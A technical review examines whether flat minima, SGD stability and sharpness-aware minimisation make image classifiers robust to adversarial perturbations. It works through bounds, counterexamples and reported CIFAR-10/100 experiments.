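Training stability and sensitivity to the input are more closely connected in deep networks than in the linear model with leftover weights. The first layer multiplies the input by weights, so a small change to the input has the same effect as a suitable small change to those weights. Ma and Ying (2021) use this fact in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* to argue that a stable optimiser leads to a robust network. They bound the input gradient by the weight gradient, relate the weight gradient to the Hessian, and use the stability of SGD to limit both. This bounds how much the output can change near a training example.

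### Input gradients and weight gradients

Write the network as f(x) = F(W₁x), where W₁ is the first layer's weight matrix and F is everything after it. Let g be the gradient of the output with respect to the product W₁x. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to W₁ is gxᵀ, which has length ‖g‖·‖x‖, and the gradient with respect to x is W₁ᵀg, which has length at most ‖W₁‖·‖g‖. Eliminating ‖g‖ gives

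‖input gradient‖ ≤ (‖W₁‖ / ‖x‖) × ‖first-layer weight gradient‖,

where ‖W₁‖ is the spectral norm. If ‖W₁‖ is 2, the picture has length 10 and the weight gradient has length 5, then a small change to the picture moves the output by at most 1 per unit of change.

In the leftover-weights model, both sides of this inequality equal ‖w‖, because the output is w·x, the weight gradient is x, and the input gradient is w. All of the model's sensitivity comes from the factor ‖W₁‖, which stability does not limit in this case.

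Ma and Ying say their argument covers convolutional networks, but the inequality can fail for these networks. A convolutional layer uses the same few weights at many positions, and its weight gradient sums the contributions from all of them, which can cancel. Suppose a layer multiplies both pixels of a picture by the same weight w, and the next layer subtracts the second result from the first. For the picture (1, 1), the output is w − w = 0 for every w, so the weight gradient is zero, but the input gradient is (w, −w), which can be arbitrarily large.

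### Curvature at an exact fit

Ma and Ying assume that the network has a single number as its output, that training minimises the square loss (the average of ½(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² over n examples), and that the network fits every example exactly. Let aᵢ be the gradient of the output on example i with respect to all the weights. The Hessian of the square loss has two parts. One is the average of the matrices aᵢaᵢᵀ. The other multiplies the network's remaining errors by the output's second derivatives, so it vanishes at an exact fit. The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, and the trace of aᵢaᵢᵀ is ‖aᵢ‖². Therefore

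trace of the Hessian = average of ‖aᵢ‖² over the training examples.

Together with the first inequality, this means the average squared input gradient is at most ‖W₁‖² times the trace, divided by the smallest ‖xᵢ‖². A flat minimum with a small ‖W₁‖ therefore has a small average input gradient on the training data.

The exact fit also fixes the margin. If the labels are −1 and +1 and the output's sign decides the class, the output for every training example is exactly 1 away from the decision boundary at 0. Enlarging all the outputs would spoil the fit, so in this setting a limit on how much the output can change directly limits what an attacker can do.

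The trace is also the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, but stability under full-batch gradient descent limits only the largest one. Lowell and Kastner write the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian's main part as a product of two factors. For a network with one output, these are the average of ‖aᵢ‖² and an overlap ratio, which measures how far the examples share a steep direction. If all the gradients are perpendicular and equally long, the overlap is 1/n. With 50,000 examples, each ‖aᵢ‖² could then be 50,000 times the sharpness. A network with low sharpness can therefore still have outputs that react strongly, on every example, to changes in its weights.

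### Where stochastic gradient descent can settle

Close to an exact fit, a step of SGD with batch size B multiplies a deviation in the weights by

I − (η/B) × (sum of aᵢaᵢᵀ over the batch).

This update operator changes randomly from step to step, so the definition of stability has to account for chance. Ma and Ying call a minimum linearly stable of order k if the average k-th power of the deviation never exceeds a fixed multiple of its starting size. Order 1 concerns the average deviation, and order 2 the average squared deviation. Higher orders give more weight to rare, large deviations.

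Suppose each step multiplies a single weight's deviation from the minimum by either 0.5 or −1.2, with equal probability. The factor averages −0.35 and its square averages 0.845, so the minimum is stable at orders 1 and 2. The factor's fourth power averages 1.07, so the minimum is unstable at order 4.

If a minimum is stable of order k, Ma and Ying prove that for each weight j

average over i of (aᵢⱼ)²ᵏ ≤ 2ᵏBᵏ⁻¹ / ηᵏ,

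where aᵢⱼ is the j-th entry of aᵢ. For k = 1 the right-hand side is 2/η, the same threshold as at the edge of stability, and the batch size cancels. Batch size matters only at higher orders. One very steep example barely changes an average over 50,000 examples, but it dominates any batch of 20 that contains it.

High-order stability is a demanding assumption. Successful training doesn't show that a minimum is stable at order 10, or even at order 4. The one-weight example is a counterexample at order 4 to Ma and Ying's statement that SGD can never converge to a minimum that is not linearly stable. Two steps, one of each kind, multiply the size of the deviation by 0.6, so almost every run converges. The average fourth power still grows without limit because a few runs have unusually many steps that multiply the deviation by −1.2.

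Wu, Wang and Su (2022), in *The alignment property of SGD noise*, also analyse the linear stability of SGD under square loss. They limit the Hessian's Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared eigenvalues, to

(1/η) × √(B/μ₀),

where μ₀ is a lower bound on how strongly the random part of the gradient falls along steep directions. They prove that μ₀ does not shrink with network size for linear networks and for models with fixed random features. For other networks they measured the alignment, and in one convolutional network it fell only from about 1.05 to 1.0 as they made the network more than 100 times larger. With μ₀ = 1, B = 20 and η = 0.1, the limit on the Frobenius norm is about 45. At an exact fit to 50,000 examples the Hessian has at most 50,000 non-zero eigenvalues, so the trace is at most √50,000 × 45, or about 10,000, and the root-mean-square weight gradient is at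 most 100. *On the Implicit Flatness Bias of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) applies linear stability analysis to SAM.

### The bound near a training example

The results so far concern the training examples, but an attacker moves away from them. Suppose the attacker changes a training picture xᵢ to x. A change to W₁ of size at most ‖W₁‖·‖x − xᵢ‖/‖xᵢ‖ would give xᵢ the same first-layer output as x. For example, suppose ‖W₁‖ = 2 and xᵢ is a uniformly mid-grey CIFAR-10 picture, which has length 27.7 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. An ℓ2 change of 0.5 to the picture then corresponds to a weight change of at most 0.036.

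Ma and Ying then assume local smoothness, meaning that within some distance of the trained weights the weight gradient stays below C times its size at the minimum plus one, for a constant C. Their Theorem 7 states that if x lies within δ of a training example, and δ is small enough for the matching weight change to stay inside the smooth region, then

|f(x) − f(xᵢ)| ≤ C√d × (‖W₁ᵀ‖₂ₖ / smallest ‖xᵢ‖₂ₖ) × [(2nw/B)^(1/2k) × √(2B/η) + 1] × δ.

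Here d is the number of input values and w is the number of weights. For a vector, ‖·‖₂ₖ is the 2k-th root of the sum of its entries' 2k-th powers. For a matrix, it is the largest factor by which the matrix can scale a vector's ‖·‖₂ₖ norm.

The theorem requires an exact fit, a scalar output, square loss, stability of order k, local smoothness at every training example, and an input close to a training example. The last condition matters because evaluators measure robust accuracy on test images, and the theorem covers an attack on a test image only if the altered image is within δ of some training image.

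With n = 50,000 examples, w = 1,000,000 weights, B = 20 and η = 0.1, √(2B/η) is 20, and (2nw/B)^(1/2k) is about 70,700 for k = 1 and 3.05 for k = 10. Their product is about 1.4 million for k = 1 and 61 for k = 10. Even 61 is far too large to be useful. For CIFAR-10 pictures, √d is 55 and ‖xᵢ‖₂₀ is at most 1.5. If C and the norm of W₁ are both 1, the theorem allows an ℓ2 change of 0.5 in the input to move the output by more than 1,100, when a move of 1 is enough to reach the boundary.

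Part of this looseness comes from the proof. Ma and Ying apply the stability condition to one weight at a time and add up the results, which makes the bound grow with the number of weights. Applying the same condition along an example's own gradient gives ‖aᵢ‖² ≤ 2n/η for order 1 and

‖aᵢ‖² ≤ (B/η) × (1 + (n/B)^(1/k))

for even orders, and w no longer appears. The table compares the two for the same settings. The last column gives the limit as k grows.

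| | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 10 | k → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor in Theorem 7 | 1,400,000 | 5,300 | 61 | 20 |
| Largest ‖aᵢ‖, tested along the example's own gradient | 1,000 | 101 | 25 | 20 |

With ‖W₁‖ = 2 and the mid-grey picture, a weight gradient of 25 limits the input gradient to about 1.8. To first order, an ℓ2 change of 0.5 then moves the output by at most 0.9, just short of the boundary. At order 1 the same calculation gives 36. So whether this kind of theory can guarantee anything depends mostly on the order at which the minimum is stable, which Ma and Ying do not measure.

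A bound that is too large to certify anything can still suggest which settings help. Apart from the added 1, the bracketed factor in Theorem 7 is proportional to 1/√η at every order, so quadrupling the learning rate halves it. Batch size has no effect at k = 1, but at k = 10 the factor grows as B^0.45, so quartering the batch size reduces the factor to a little over half. A smoother function, with a smaller C, also has a smaller bound. But these changes only lower an upper limit, and if the true sensitivity is far below that limit, it may not change. C and ‖W₁‖ may also change with the learning rate.

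### Measured gradients

Ma and Ying tested the predicted direction on two kinds of network. They trained fully connected networks with three hidden layers of 500 units on five classes of FashionMNIST, a dataset of small grey pictures of clothing, and small VGG-style convolutional networks on two classes of CIFAR-10. Both tasks used 1,000 training images per class. They varied the learning rate with the batch size fixed at 20, and the batch size with the learning rate fixed at 0.1, training five networks at each setting for 100,000 steps. For each trained network, they plotted the root-mean-square weight gradient over the training images against the root-mean-square input gradient.

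The two quantities correlated strongly on both datasets. Larger learning rates and smaller batches tended to make both quantities small, as the theory suggests. The plots looked similar for a ResNet trained on ten of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100. The convolutional results are more informative because the inequality between the two gradients doesn't strictly apply to layers that share weights. In the fully connected network, some correlation is unavoidable because both gradients contain the same factor g.

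These experiments have the shared-cause problem described earlier, because the learning rate or batch size could lower both gradients separately. Ma and Ying also did not test the networks against adversarial attacks. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) argues that we should not expect flatness of the loss on clean images to correlate with robustness.

The bound also contains ‖W₁‖, which stability does not directly control. In the FashionMNIST network, the average ‖W₁‖ rose from 1.03 at the start to 1.22 after 1,000 steps and 2.01 after 10,000, then levelled off at 2.27 by step 50,000. Training therefore loosened this part of the bound by a factor of 2.2. Ma and Ying take the levelling off as evidence that the first layer does not keep growing, though they report it for only one architecture. *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU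 Networks* (2023) points out that their bound extends to deep networks but depends on the first-layer norm, which can be large in general.

### The rescaling objection

Dinh and colleagues raised a more basic objection to sharpness in 2017. Rescaling a network's layers can change the curvature of its loss without changing the function it computes. The ReLU activation function keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In the network f(x) = w₂·relu(w₁x) with positive weights, the output for positive x is w₁w₂x, so the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same function. The gradient of the output with respect to the weights is (w₂x, w₁x), and at an exact fit to a single example the trace of the Hessian is (w₁² + w₂²)x².

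| Weights (w₁, w₂) | (1, 1) | (10, 0.1) | (0.1, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trace of the Hessian | 2x² | about 100x² | about 100x² |
| Bound on the input gradient from ‖W₁‖ and the trace | 1.41 | 100 | 1.00 |

All three networks are equally robust, but two of them have about 50 times the curvature of the third. The bound holds for all three and is tightest for one of the two sharp networks. A flat minimum with a small first layer guarantees a small input gradient, but the gradient can also be small at a sharp minimum.

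Ma and Ying reply that SGD does not in practice find such unbalanced solutions. In the example, gradient flow keeps w₁² − w₂² constant, so weights that start with equal sizes keep equal sizes. If D is this difference and s = w₁w₂ is the slope of the function, the trace is

x² × √(D² + 4s²).

For balanced weights, D is 0 and the trace is 2|s|x², so curvature measures sensitivity exactly. For weights (10, 0.1), D is 99.99, and the trace would stay near 100x² even if the slope fell from 1 to 0.01. Each step of finite size multiplies D by 1 − η²q², where q is the derivative of the loss with respect to the slope, so the layers become more balanced unless the steps are very large.

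Stability itself also rules out the most unbalanced copies. With x = 1, the sharpness at (10, 0.1) is about 100. At η = 0.1 the stability threshold is 20, so gradient descent can settle at (1, 1) but not at (10, 0.1). It could still settle at (4, 0.25), where the sharpness is 16, eight times that of the balanced copy at (1, 1).

The reply needs some care in larger networks. Ma and Ying describe a nearly constant difference between matrices built from the weights of successive layers, but with ReLU, gradient flow exactly preserves only the diagonal of that difference. This means that for each hidden unit, the squared length of the incoming weights (including any bias) minus that of the outgoing weights stays constant. That is enough to answer the objection, because rescaling acts on each unit separately. But Adam breaks this balance even with infinitely small steps, because it scales the updates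 to a unit's incoming and outgoing weights differently. The argument therefore gives little support for comparing the sharpness of a network trained with SGD to that of one trained with Adam.

### Deeper layers and cross-entropy

Lowell and Kastner derive the link between the two kinds of gradient for every layer of a fully connected network with any number of outputs. If z is the signal entering a layer and u is the result of its linear step, including a bias, then the layer's total squared weight gradient equals (1 + ‖z‖²) times the squared gradient of the outputs with respect to u. The bias contributes the 1, so the equation still limits sensitivity for a completely black picture (‖x‖ = 0), where the first-layer inequality gives no limit. However, curvature in a deep layer only reflects sensitivity to changes at that layer, so a bound on sensitivity to the picture must also account for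 how much all the earlier layers stretch changes to it.

Lowell and Kastner's analysis also covers cross-entropy, but there the curvature contains an additional factor that depends on the network's confidence. With two classes, this factor is p(1 − p), where p is the network's probability for the correct class. Take a linear model with a score of wx on an example with x = 1. Increasing w from 1 to 10 makes the score ten times as sensitive to the input, but p rises from 0.73 to 0.99995 and the curvature falls by a factor of about 4,300. The cross-entropy loss on a correctly classified example keeps falling as confidence rises, so no finite weights bring it to zero. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a linear model can separate the classes perfectly. Its weights then grow without limit and its Hessian goes to zero, so comparisons of flatness need a correction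 for scale.

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, extend the argument to cross-entropy from the other end of the network. They treat everything before the last weight matrix W as a feature extractor and convert a change in the features into a change in W. Their relative sharpness is ‖W‖² times the trace of the last layer's Hessian. For one example it equals

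‖W‖² × ‖features‖² × (sum over classes of p(1 − p)).

The factor ‖W‖² only partly corrects for scale. In the linear example it grows 100-fold while the confidence factor falls 4,300-fold, so the relative sharpness still drops by a factor of 43. The argument also assumes a Lipschitz constant L for the feature extractor, which means it assumes a bound on the sensitivity of most of the network. Walter and colleagues conclude that flatness gives robustness only locally, around the points where we measure it. They also say the bound is not meant to be a tight guarantee in practice.

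*When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) shows that the bound is invalid. At a minimum of the average loss, the gradients of single examples cancel one another but need not be zero. Walter and colleagues drop these gradients and keep only the curvature terms. Opazo's counterexample has three training examples with the same input, 1, two of them labelled 1 and the other labelled 0. The average loss is lowest when the model gives label 1 a probability of 2/3. If an attacker then changes the input from 1 to 0.99, the loss on an example labelled 1 rises by 0.00232, about 210 times the 0.000011 that the published formula allows. Ma and Ying's setting avoids this problem because an exact fit under square loss makes every example's loss gradient zero.

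Opazo also describes a symmetry in the last layer like the one in the rescaling objection. Adding the same vector to every class's weights shifts all the scores equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it can make the relative sharpness arbitrarily large. Subtracting the average of the class weights before measuring sharpness prevents this.

Restoring the missing term gives a valid bound. For a change of length r in the features,

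rise in loss ≤ r‖g‖ + (D²/8)r²,

where g is now the gradient of the example's loss with respect to the features, and D is the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes. In the counterexample the bound is 0.002317, just above the true rise of 0.002316.

Opazo also checked five ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, using 2,048 test images and moving the features in the direction of steepest loss. For changes of up to 0.3% of the features' length, the loss always rose by more than the quadratic curvature term. At 0.1%, the missing first-order term was typically about 11 times the curvature term. The repaired bound always held. It was typically 4% above the true rise for the smallest changes and 38 times too large for changes of 1%. The repaired bound uses only the example's own gradient and the spread of the class weights, so it doesn't measure flatness at the minimum.

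## Experiments on flat minima and robustness

The bounds that link flatness to sensitivity are too loose to predict how robust a flat network will be in practice, so researchers have to train such networks and attack them. Most of the experiments in this section use networks trained only on clean data, and most use sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method designed to find flat minima.

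### How SAM works

SAM computes the gradient g of the loss at the current weights w and moves a fixed distance ρ along it, to w + ρg/‖g‖, where the loss is higher. It computes a second gradient there, then returns to w and takes an ordinary step using the second gradient. For the earlier loss 5w₁² + ½w₂², with both weights at 1 and ρ = 0.1, the gradient is (10, 1) at w and about (10.995, 1.010) at the shifted weights. The shift increases the gradient by about 10% in the steep direction and 1% in the flat one.

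The method approximately minimises the highest loss within distance ρ of w instead of the loss at w itself. Suppose two minima both have a loss of zero, one with curvature 10 and the other with curvature 1. Moving the weights by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.05 at the sharper minimum and by 0.005 at the flatter one, so the flatter one scores better. The problem has the same two layers as adversarial training, but the inner one perturbs the weights instead of the input:

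minimise over w the average of [ the largest loss(x, y; w + ε) over all ε of length at most ρ ]

SAM approximates its inner maximum with a single gradient step, which doubles the computation needed for training. Adversarial training with ten-step PGD adds about ten times the computation of ordinary training.

Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023) argue in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness* that SAM should make networks more robust because changing a layer's weights has a similar effect to changing its input. In a linear layer z = Wx, changing the input by δ adds Wδ to the output, while changing the weights by E adds Ex. A network that tolerates weight changes may therefore also tolerate some input changes. Ma and Ying's bound also depends on exchanging one kind of change for the other. But SAM normally applies one weight change to a whole batch, whereas an attacker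 chooses a new δ for each image, so SAM trains the network against weaker perturbations than an attacker can use.

Wei and colleagues also analyse a small model. The label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y with probability p, and each of d weak features has mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small. An attacker can shift every weak feature by ε, which makes these features much less informative about the label. If a linear classifier gives each weak feature a weight of 1, the most accurate weight for the strong feature is ln(p/(1 − p))/(2η). Adversarial training replaces η with η − ε in this formula. With p = 0.9, η = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the weight doubles from 11 to 22, so the classifier relies more on the strong feature, which is hard to attack.

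To analyze SAM, Wei and colleagues perturb only the strong feature's weight and find that the best weight grows by a factor of about 1 + ⅔ρ². Their proof mistakenly uses w² instead of w²/(2d) in the exponent of a normal distribution, and the correct factor is 1 + ρ²/(3d). With d = 100 weak features and ρ = 0.5, SAM raises the weight from 10.986 to 10.995 rather than to 12.8. This moves the classifier in the robust direction, but by far too little to explain the gains in real networks.

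### Robust accuracy after SAM

Wei and colleagues trained PreActResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and attacked it with ten-step PGD. They averaged three runs per setting. The table gives their CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent. The first column includes the limit used in adversarial training.

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ 1/255 | ℓ∞ 2/255 | ℓ2 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SGD | 94.6 | 39.6 | 8.9 | 51.7 |
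| SAM, ρ = 0.1 | 95.6 | 45.1 | 9.4 | 56.3 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 94.7 | 56.1 | 15.6 | 64.4 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 16/255 | 94.5 | 82.2 | 61.7 | 84.5 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ 1/255 | 93.7 | 86.4 | 75.5 | 86.4 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 84.2 | 81.5 | 78.4 | 80.8 |

Robust accuracy rises with SAM's ρ, and clean accuracy doesn't fall below that of ordinary training. The same pattern holds on CIFAR-100, where SAM with ρ = 0.4 raised clean accuracy from 76.9% to 78.7% and robust accuracy at 1/255 from 13.6% to 28.3%.

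The perturbations are very small. An ℓ∞ limit of 1/255 is an eighth of the usual limit. An ℓ2 limit of 32/255 is a quarter of the leaderboard's, and if an attacker spread it evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, each colour value would change by about 0.6/255. Interpolating between the figures for 1/255 and 2/255 suggests that the SAM network with ρ = 0.4 is as accurate at about 1.4/255 as the ordinary network is at 1/255 (39.6%). By this estimate, SAM lets the network withstand perturbations about 40% larger, which is a real gain but makes no practical difference at 8/255. Similarly, in Crawford and colleagues' later ResNet50 results, the gain from SAM was large at 1/255 and had vanished by 5/255.

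Wei and colleagues recommend SAM as a lightweight substitute for adversarial training when clean accuracy must not drop. Their CIFAR-10 results only weakly support this. Adversarial training at an ℓ2 limit of 16/255 reaches 94.5% clean accuracy, practically the same as ordinary training and SAM with ρ = 0.4, but its robust accuracy at 1/255 is 82.2%, compared with 56.1% for SAM. The CIFAR-100 results support the recommendation better, because the same adversarial training reaches 74.8% clean accuracy, almost four points below SAM. Adversarial training also takes several times as much compute as SAM.

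### Stronger attacks and other networks

Ten-step PGD is a weak test. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024), a longer study by some of the same researchers, added tests with AutoAttack at an ℓ2 limit of 32/255. The table gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under AutoAttack, in per cent.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
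|---|---|---|
| Adam | 93.9 / 13.9 | 76.0 / 3.4 |
| Ordinary SGD | 94.5 / 31.7 | 76.5 / 11.4 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 94.7 / 51.8 | 78.7 / 25.4 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 128/255 | 89.2 / 84.8 | 64.2 / 57.5 |

On CIFAR-10, the accuracy gain from SAM is 20 points under AutoAttack and 17 under the paper's own ten-step PGD at the same perturbation limit. If SAM had only hidden the gradients from PGD, the gain should have shrunk under AutoAttack, which includes an attack that uses no gradients. Weak attacks can also overstate the robustness of an ordinary network. At this limit, its accuracy is 51.7% in the 2023 paper, 41.5% under PGD in the 2024 paper, and 31.7% under AutoAttack.

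SAM's measured gain also depends on the baseline. The 2024 paper opens by comparing SAM's 25.4% on CIFAR-100 with Adam's 3.4%, a gain of 22 points. Ordinary SGD reaches 11.4%, so 14 points is a fairer estimate.

One CIFAR-10 result for ρ = 0.3 appears as 47.8% in one table and 57.8% in another. The lower figure is probably right, because the network's accuracy should not be higher under this attack than under PGD, which is weaker and gives 53.5% at the same limit.

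The gain also depends on the architecture. Zhang and colleagues report a gain of 11.9 points for PreActResNet-18 with ρ = 0.1, but only 2.4 points for a wider ResNet and 2.9 for a vision transformer. On Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class set of small photographs, SAM with ρ = 0.4 raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 2.5% to 10.3%, while adversarial training reached 32.8%. SAM also helped against attacks that warp the picture instead of changing its colours, raising accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 35.2% to 54.9%. It did not help against ordinary image corruption such as fog or snow, where average accuracy was 32.6% with ρ = 0.3, compared with 34.9% for SGD.

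In a test on film reviews, SAM reduced the success rate of one word-substitution attack from 22.7% to 17.1% and that of another from 84.1% to 74.5%. For semantic segmentation, where a network labels every pixel, the improvements were only one to three points.

These experiments compare values of ρ, not measured sharpness, so like Crawford and colleagues' experiment, they do not isolate sharpness as the cause of the gain. A variant called adaptive SAM scales the perturbation to the size of each weight, which makes it less sensitive to the rescaling of layers. With ρ = 0.5, it had the highest clean accuracy of any variant on CIFAR-10 (95.7%), but only 44.2% accuracy under AutoAttack. Because ρ has a different meaning in SAM and adaptive SAM, the comparison does not show that scale explains the difference.

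### Confidence can lower sharpness without moving the boundary

As the earlier linear example showed, higher confidence lowers both the curvature and Walter and colleagues' relative sharpness, but it doesn't necessarily make a network more robust. For example, a linear classifier with a score of wx chooses the first class when the score is positive. At an input of x = 1, raising w from 2 to 10 multiplies the score by 5 and cuts the curvature factor p(1 − p) from about 0.105 to about 0.000045. The decision boundary stays at x = 0, so an attacker must move the input by 1 in both cases.

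The loss along the attacker's path shows why the scaled classifier can look safer than it is:

| Input x | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss with w = 2 | 0.127 | 0.313 | 0.693 | 1.313 |
| Loss with w = 10 | 0.000045 | 0.0067 | 0.693 | 5.007 |

The scaled classifier's loss hardly changes halfway to the boundary but climbs much faster past it. If robustness means a small rise in loss, the scaled classifier is more robust than the unscaled one to small perturbations and less robust to large ones. The two are equally robust if robustness means keeping the correct answer.

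Walter and colleagues did the same with deep networks by multiplying the last layer's weights by a factor s after training. They measured the loss along a 25-step attack with a total ℓ2 limit of 0.025, weak enough that the original ResNet-18 kept 90.33% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With large s, the loss stayed almost constant for part of the attack and then rose abruptly. They call the flat stretch a basin and its end the take-off point. The table above shows the same pattern.

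They then ran ten-step PGD at the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Measured robust accuracy was 0% at s = 1 and 93% at s = 100, as high as clean accuracy. Relative sharpness correlated strongly with measured robust accuracy across the scaled networks. But the adversarial examples found at s = 1 also fooled all the scaled versions, so the correlation was entirely a product of gradient masking.

Numerical underflow is a likely explanation. If the correct class leads by 2, scaling by 100 makes the lead 200, and the probability of the other class becomes about e^(−200), or 10^(−87). The 32-bit numbers normally used for training can't represent anything that small, so the computed gradient is exactly zero and PGD has no direction to follow. AutoAttack should be much less affected, because Square Attack doesn't use gradients and another of its attacks uses a loss that ignores the scale of the scores. Inflated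 confidence alone should therefore not produce SAM's 20-point gain under AutoAttack, which is a further reason to take that result seriously.

Walter and colleagues also try to prove that confidence drives a family of sharpness measures to zero, including measures that use all layers. In a ReLU network, the curvature (Hessian) with respect to an earlier layer's weights comes from the curvature at the output, propagated back through the later layers. On a correctly classified example, scaling up the scores shrinks the output curvature exponentially, while the weights grow only in proportion to the scale. Any measure that multiplies a power of the weights' size by a positive power of the Hessian's size must therefore go to zero. Their Lemma 11 is too broad as written because its condition uses 1 plus the Hessian's size, so even a constant measure satisfies it. Removing the 1 and requiring a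 positive power repairs the result, which still covers relative sharpness.

The same paper's robustness bound, whose missing gradient term Opazo identified, has a ceiling even where that gradient is negligible. As relative sharpness goes to zero, the guaranteed radius approaches

(r/L²) × (24τ/(km))^(1/3),

where τ is the permitted rise in loss, r the smallest feature length, L the Lipschitz constant of the feature extractor, k the number of classes and m the number of features. With ten classes, 512 features, r = 1 and τ = 2.3, this is 0.22 for L = 1 but 0.0022 for L = 10. A perfectly flat last layer can't compensate for sensitive features.

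### Flat regions beyond the decision boundary

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2024), in *The Uncanny Valley*, attacked four kinds of network trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and measured relative sharpness at the attacked picture after every step of a ten-step PGD attack with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. On CIFAR-10, sharpness rose until about the third step, around when the predicted label changed, and then fell almost to zero while the loss kept rising. The attack ended in a flat region where the network was confidently wrong, which they call an uncanny valley. On CIFAR-100, the clean pictures already had fairly high sharpness, but the attack again ended in a flat region.

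This follows from the formula for relative sharpness, which for a given example depends on the sizes of the weights and features and on the class probabilities, but not on which class is correct. With two classes, if an attack lowers the probability p of the correct class from 0.99 to 0.5 and then to 0.01, the factor p(1 − p) rises from 0.0099 to 0.25 and then falls back to 0.0099. A confident mistake is therefore as flat as a confident correct answer. PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, but an attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation would stop near the decision boundary, where sharpness is high.

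Adversarial training moved the flat regions further from the original inputs. Walter and colleagues trained a wide ResNet at perturbation limits from 1/255 to 8/255 and attacked each version at 12/255. Sharpness peaked later in the attack for networks trained at larger limits, and attacks on those trained above 5/255 stayed in sharp regions throughout. A 50-step attack at 24/255 reached flat regions in these networks too. The pattern was less clear in three language models, where the average attack did not reach a truly flat region.

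In the later study, Walter and colleagues tried using this pattern to detect attacks. A single threshold on relative sharpness separated clean from adversarial CIFAR-10 pictures with about 92% accuracy, a result they describe as preliminary. An attacker who knows about the threshold may be able to evade it. Sharpness falls continuously from its peak almost to zero on the far side of the boundary, so at some point it matches the clean picture's value, and the attacker can stop there.

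These results show that flatness at an input is not a sign that the network's answer is correct. Flat minima could still be linked to robustness, because the results compare different inputs to the same network, whereas a ranking by sharpness compares different networks.

### The local learning coefficient

Curvature describes the loss only very close to a minimum, and it is zero in many directions in large networks. The local learning coefficient, which comes from algebraic geometry, measures how degenerate a minimum is, meaning how much room the weights have to move with almost no increase in loss. Let V(t) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within t of the loss at the minimum. As t goes to zero, V(t) shrinks in proportion to t^λ, apart from a possible logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the coefficient, and it is lower for more degenerate minima.

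For the loss w², the weights whose loss is within t of the minimum form an interval of length 2√t, so the coefficient λ, which is the exponent of t, is 1/2. For w⁴, the interval has length 2t^(1/4) and λ is 1/4. With two weights, λ is 1 for w₁² + w₂², but 1/2 if the loss doesn't depend on the second weight. Multiplying w² by 100 raises its curvature from 2 to 200 but leaves λ unchanged. The coefficient therefore avoids the objection that rescaling layers changes curvature. Software estimates λ by sampling weights near the trained ones, and these estimates can be noisy.

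*Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of Singular Learning Theory*, an informal write-up, compares the coefficient with robustness in very small networks. The networks are fully connected, with one to three hidden layers of 8 to 128 units, and classify artificial 3×3 images into three classes. For each test image, a PGD attack finds the perturbation needed to change the network's answer. The main measure is the share of test images for which a perturbation within a given limit changes the answer.

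Across architectures, a higher coefficient per weight correlated with more successful attacks in most settings, including among networks trained only on clean data. The correlation appeared for the coefficients of the input and output layers but not the hidden layers. Dividing by the number of weights makes these results harder to interpret, because network size alone could produce the correlation by affecting both the coefficient per weight and robustness.

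In some measurements during training, but not all, the coefficient rose as robustness fell. Larger batches led to a higher coefficient and lower robustness. But when training continued for up to 192 epochs (passes through the data), robustness declined while the coefficient hardly changed. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the coefficient of the ordinarily trained network rose as its robustness fell.

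The write-up also estimates a coefficient for each of several test pictures, using random nearby points given the same label as the picture. Over 32 pictures and ten epochs, higher coefficients tended to go with smaller successful perturbations. The trend did not hold for the pictures that were easiest to attack, which a warning measure most needs to identify. The plots also leave out negative estimates. The true coefficient at a minimum can't be negative, so either the estimator had failed or the weights were not at a minimum. The results justify testing the coefficient on larger networks with stronger attacks, but they are too limited to establish it as a predictor.

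### Comparing pictures and comparing networks

Within one network, sharpness gives some indication of which pictures are easy to attack. Walter and colleagues measured relative sharpness at clean CIFAR-10 test pictures and found that those with lower sharpness tended to have wider basins. The correlation was weaker on CIFAR-100. The basins extended at most to the attack's ℓ2 limit of 0.025, a twentieth of the leaderboard's limit.

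We would expect some correlation of this kind because confidence depends on the margin. With two classes, a margin of 2 gives p(1 − p) = 0.105 and a margin of 4 gives 0.018. If the features of two pictures have similar lengths, ranking the pictures by relative sharpness is therefore the same as ranking them by margin, and the margin is easier to compute. This works because the same network scores both pictures, so their scores are on the same scale.

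That scale can differ between networks. Walter and colleagues repeated the experiment on a ResNet-18 that they had adversarially trained at 8/255. Its basins were about 20 times wider than the ordinary network's, but the trace of its last-layer Hessian was about 1.0, compared with 0.6 for the ordinary network. They attribute the difference mainly to the adversarially trained network's lower confidence. Of these two networks, the flatter one by Hessian trace was less robust. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* reports a correlation of 0.85 between flatness and robustness, but it measures the flatness of the loss on attacked pictures.

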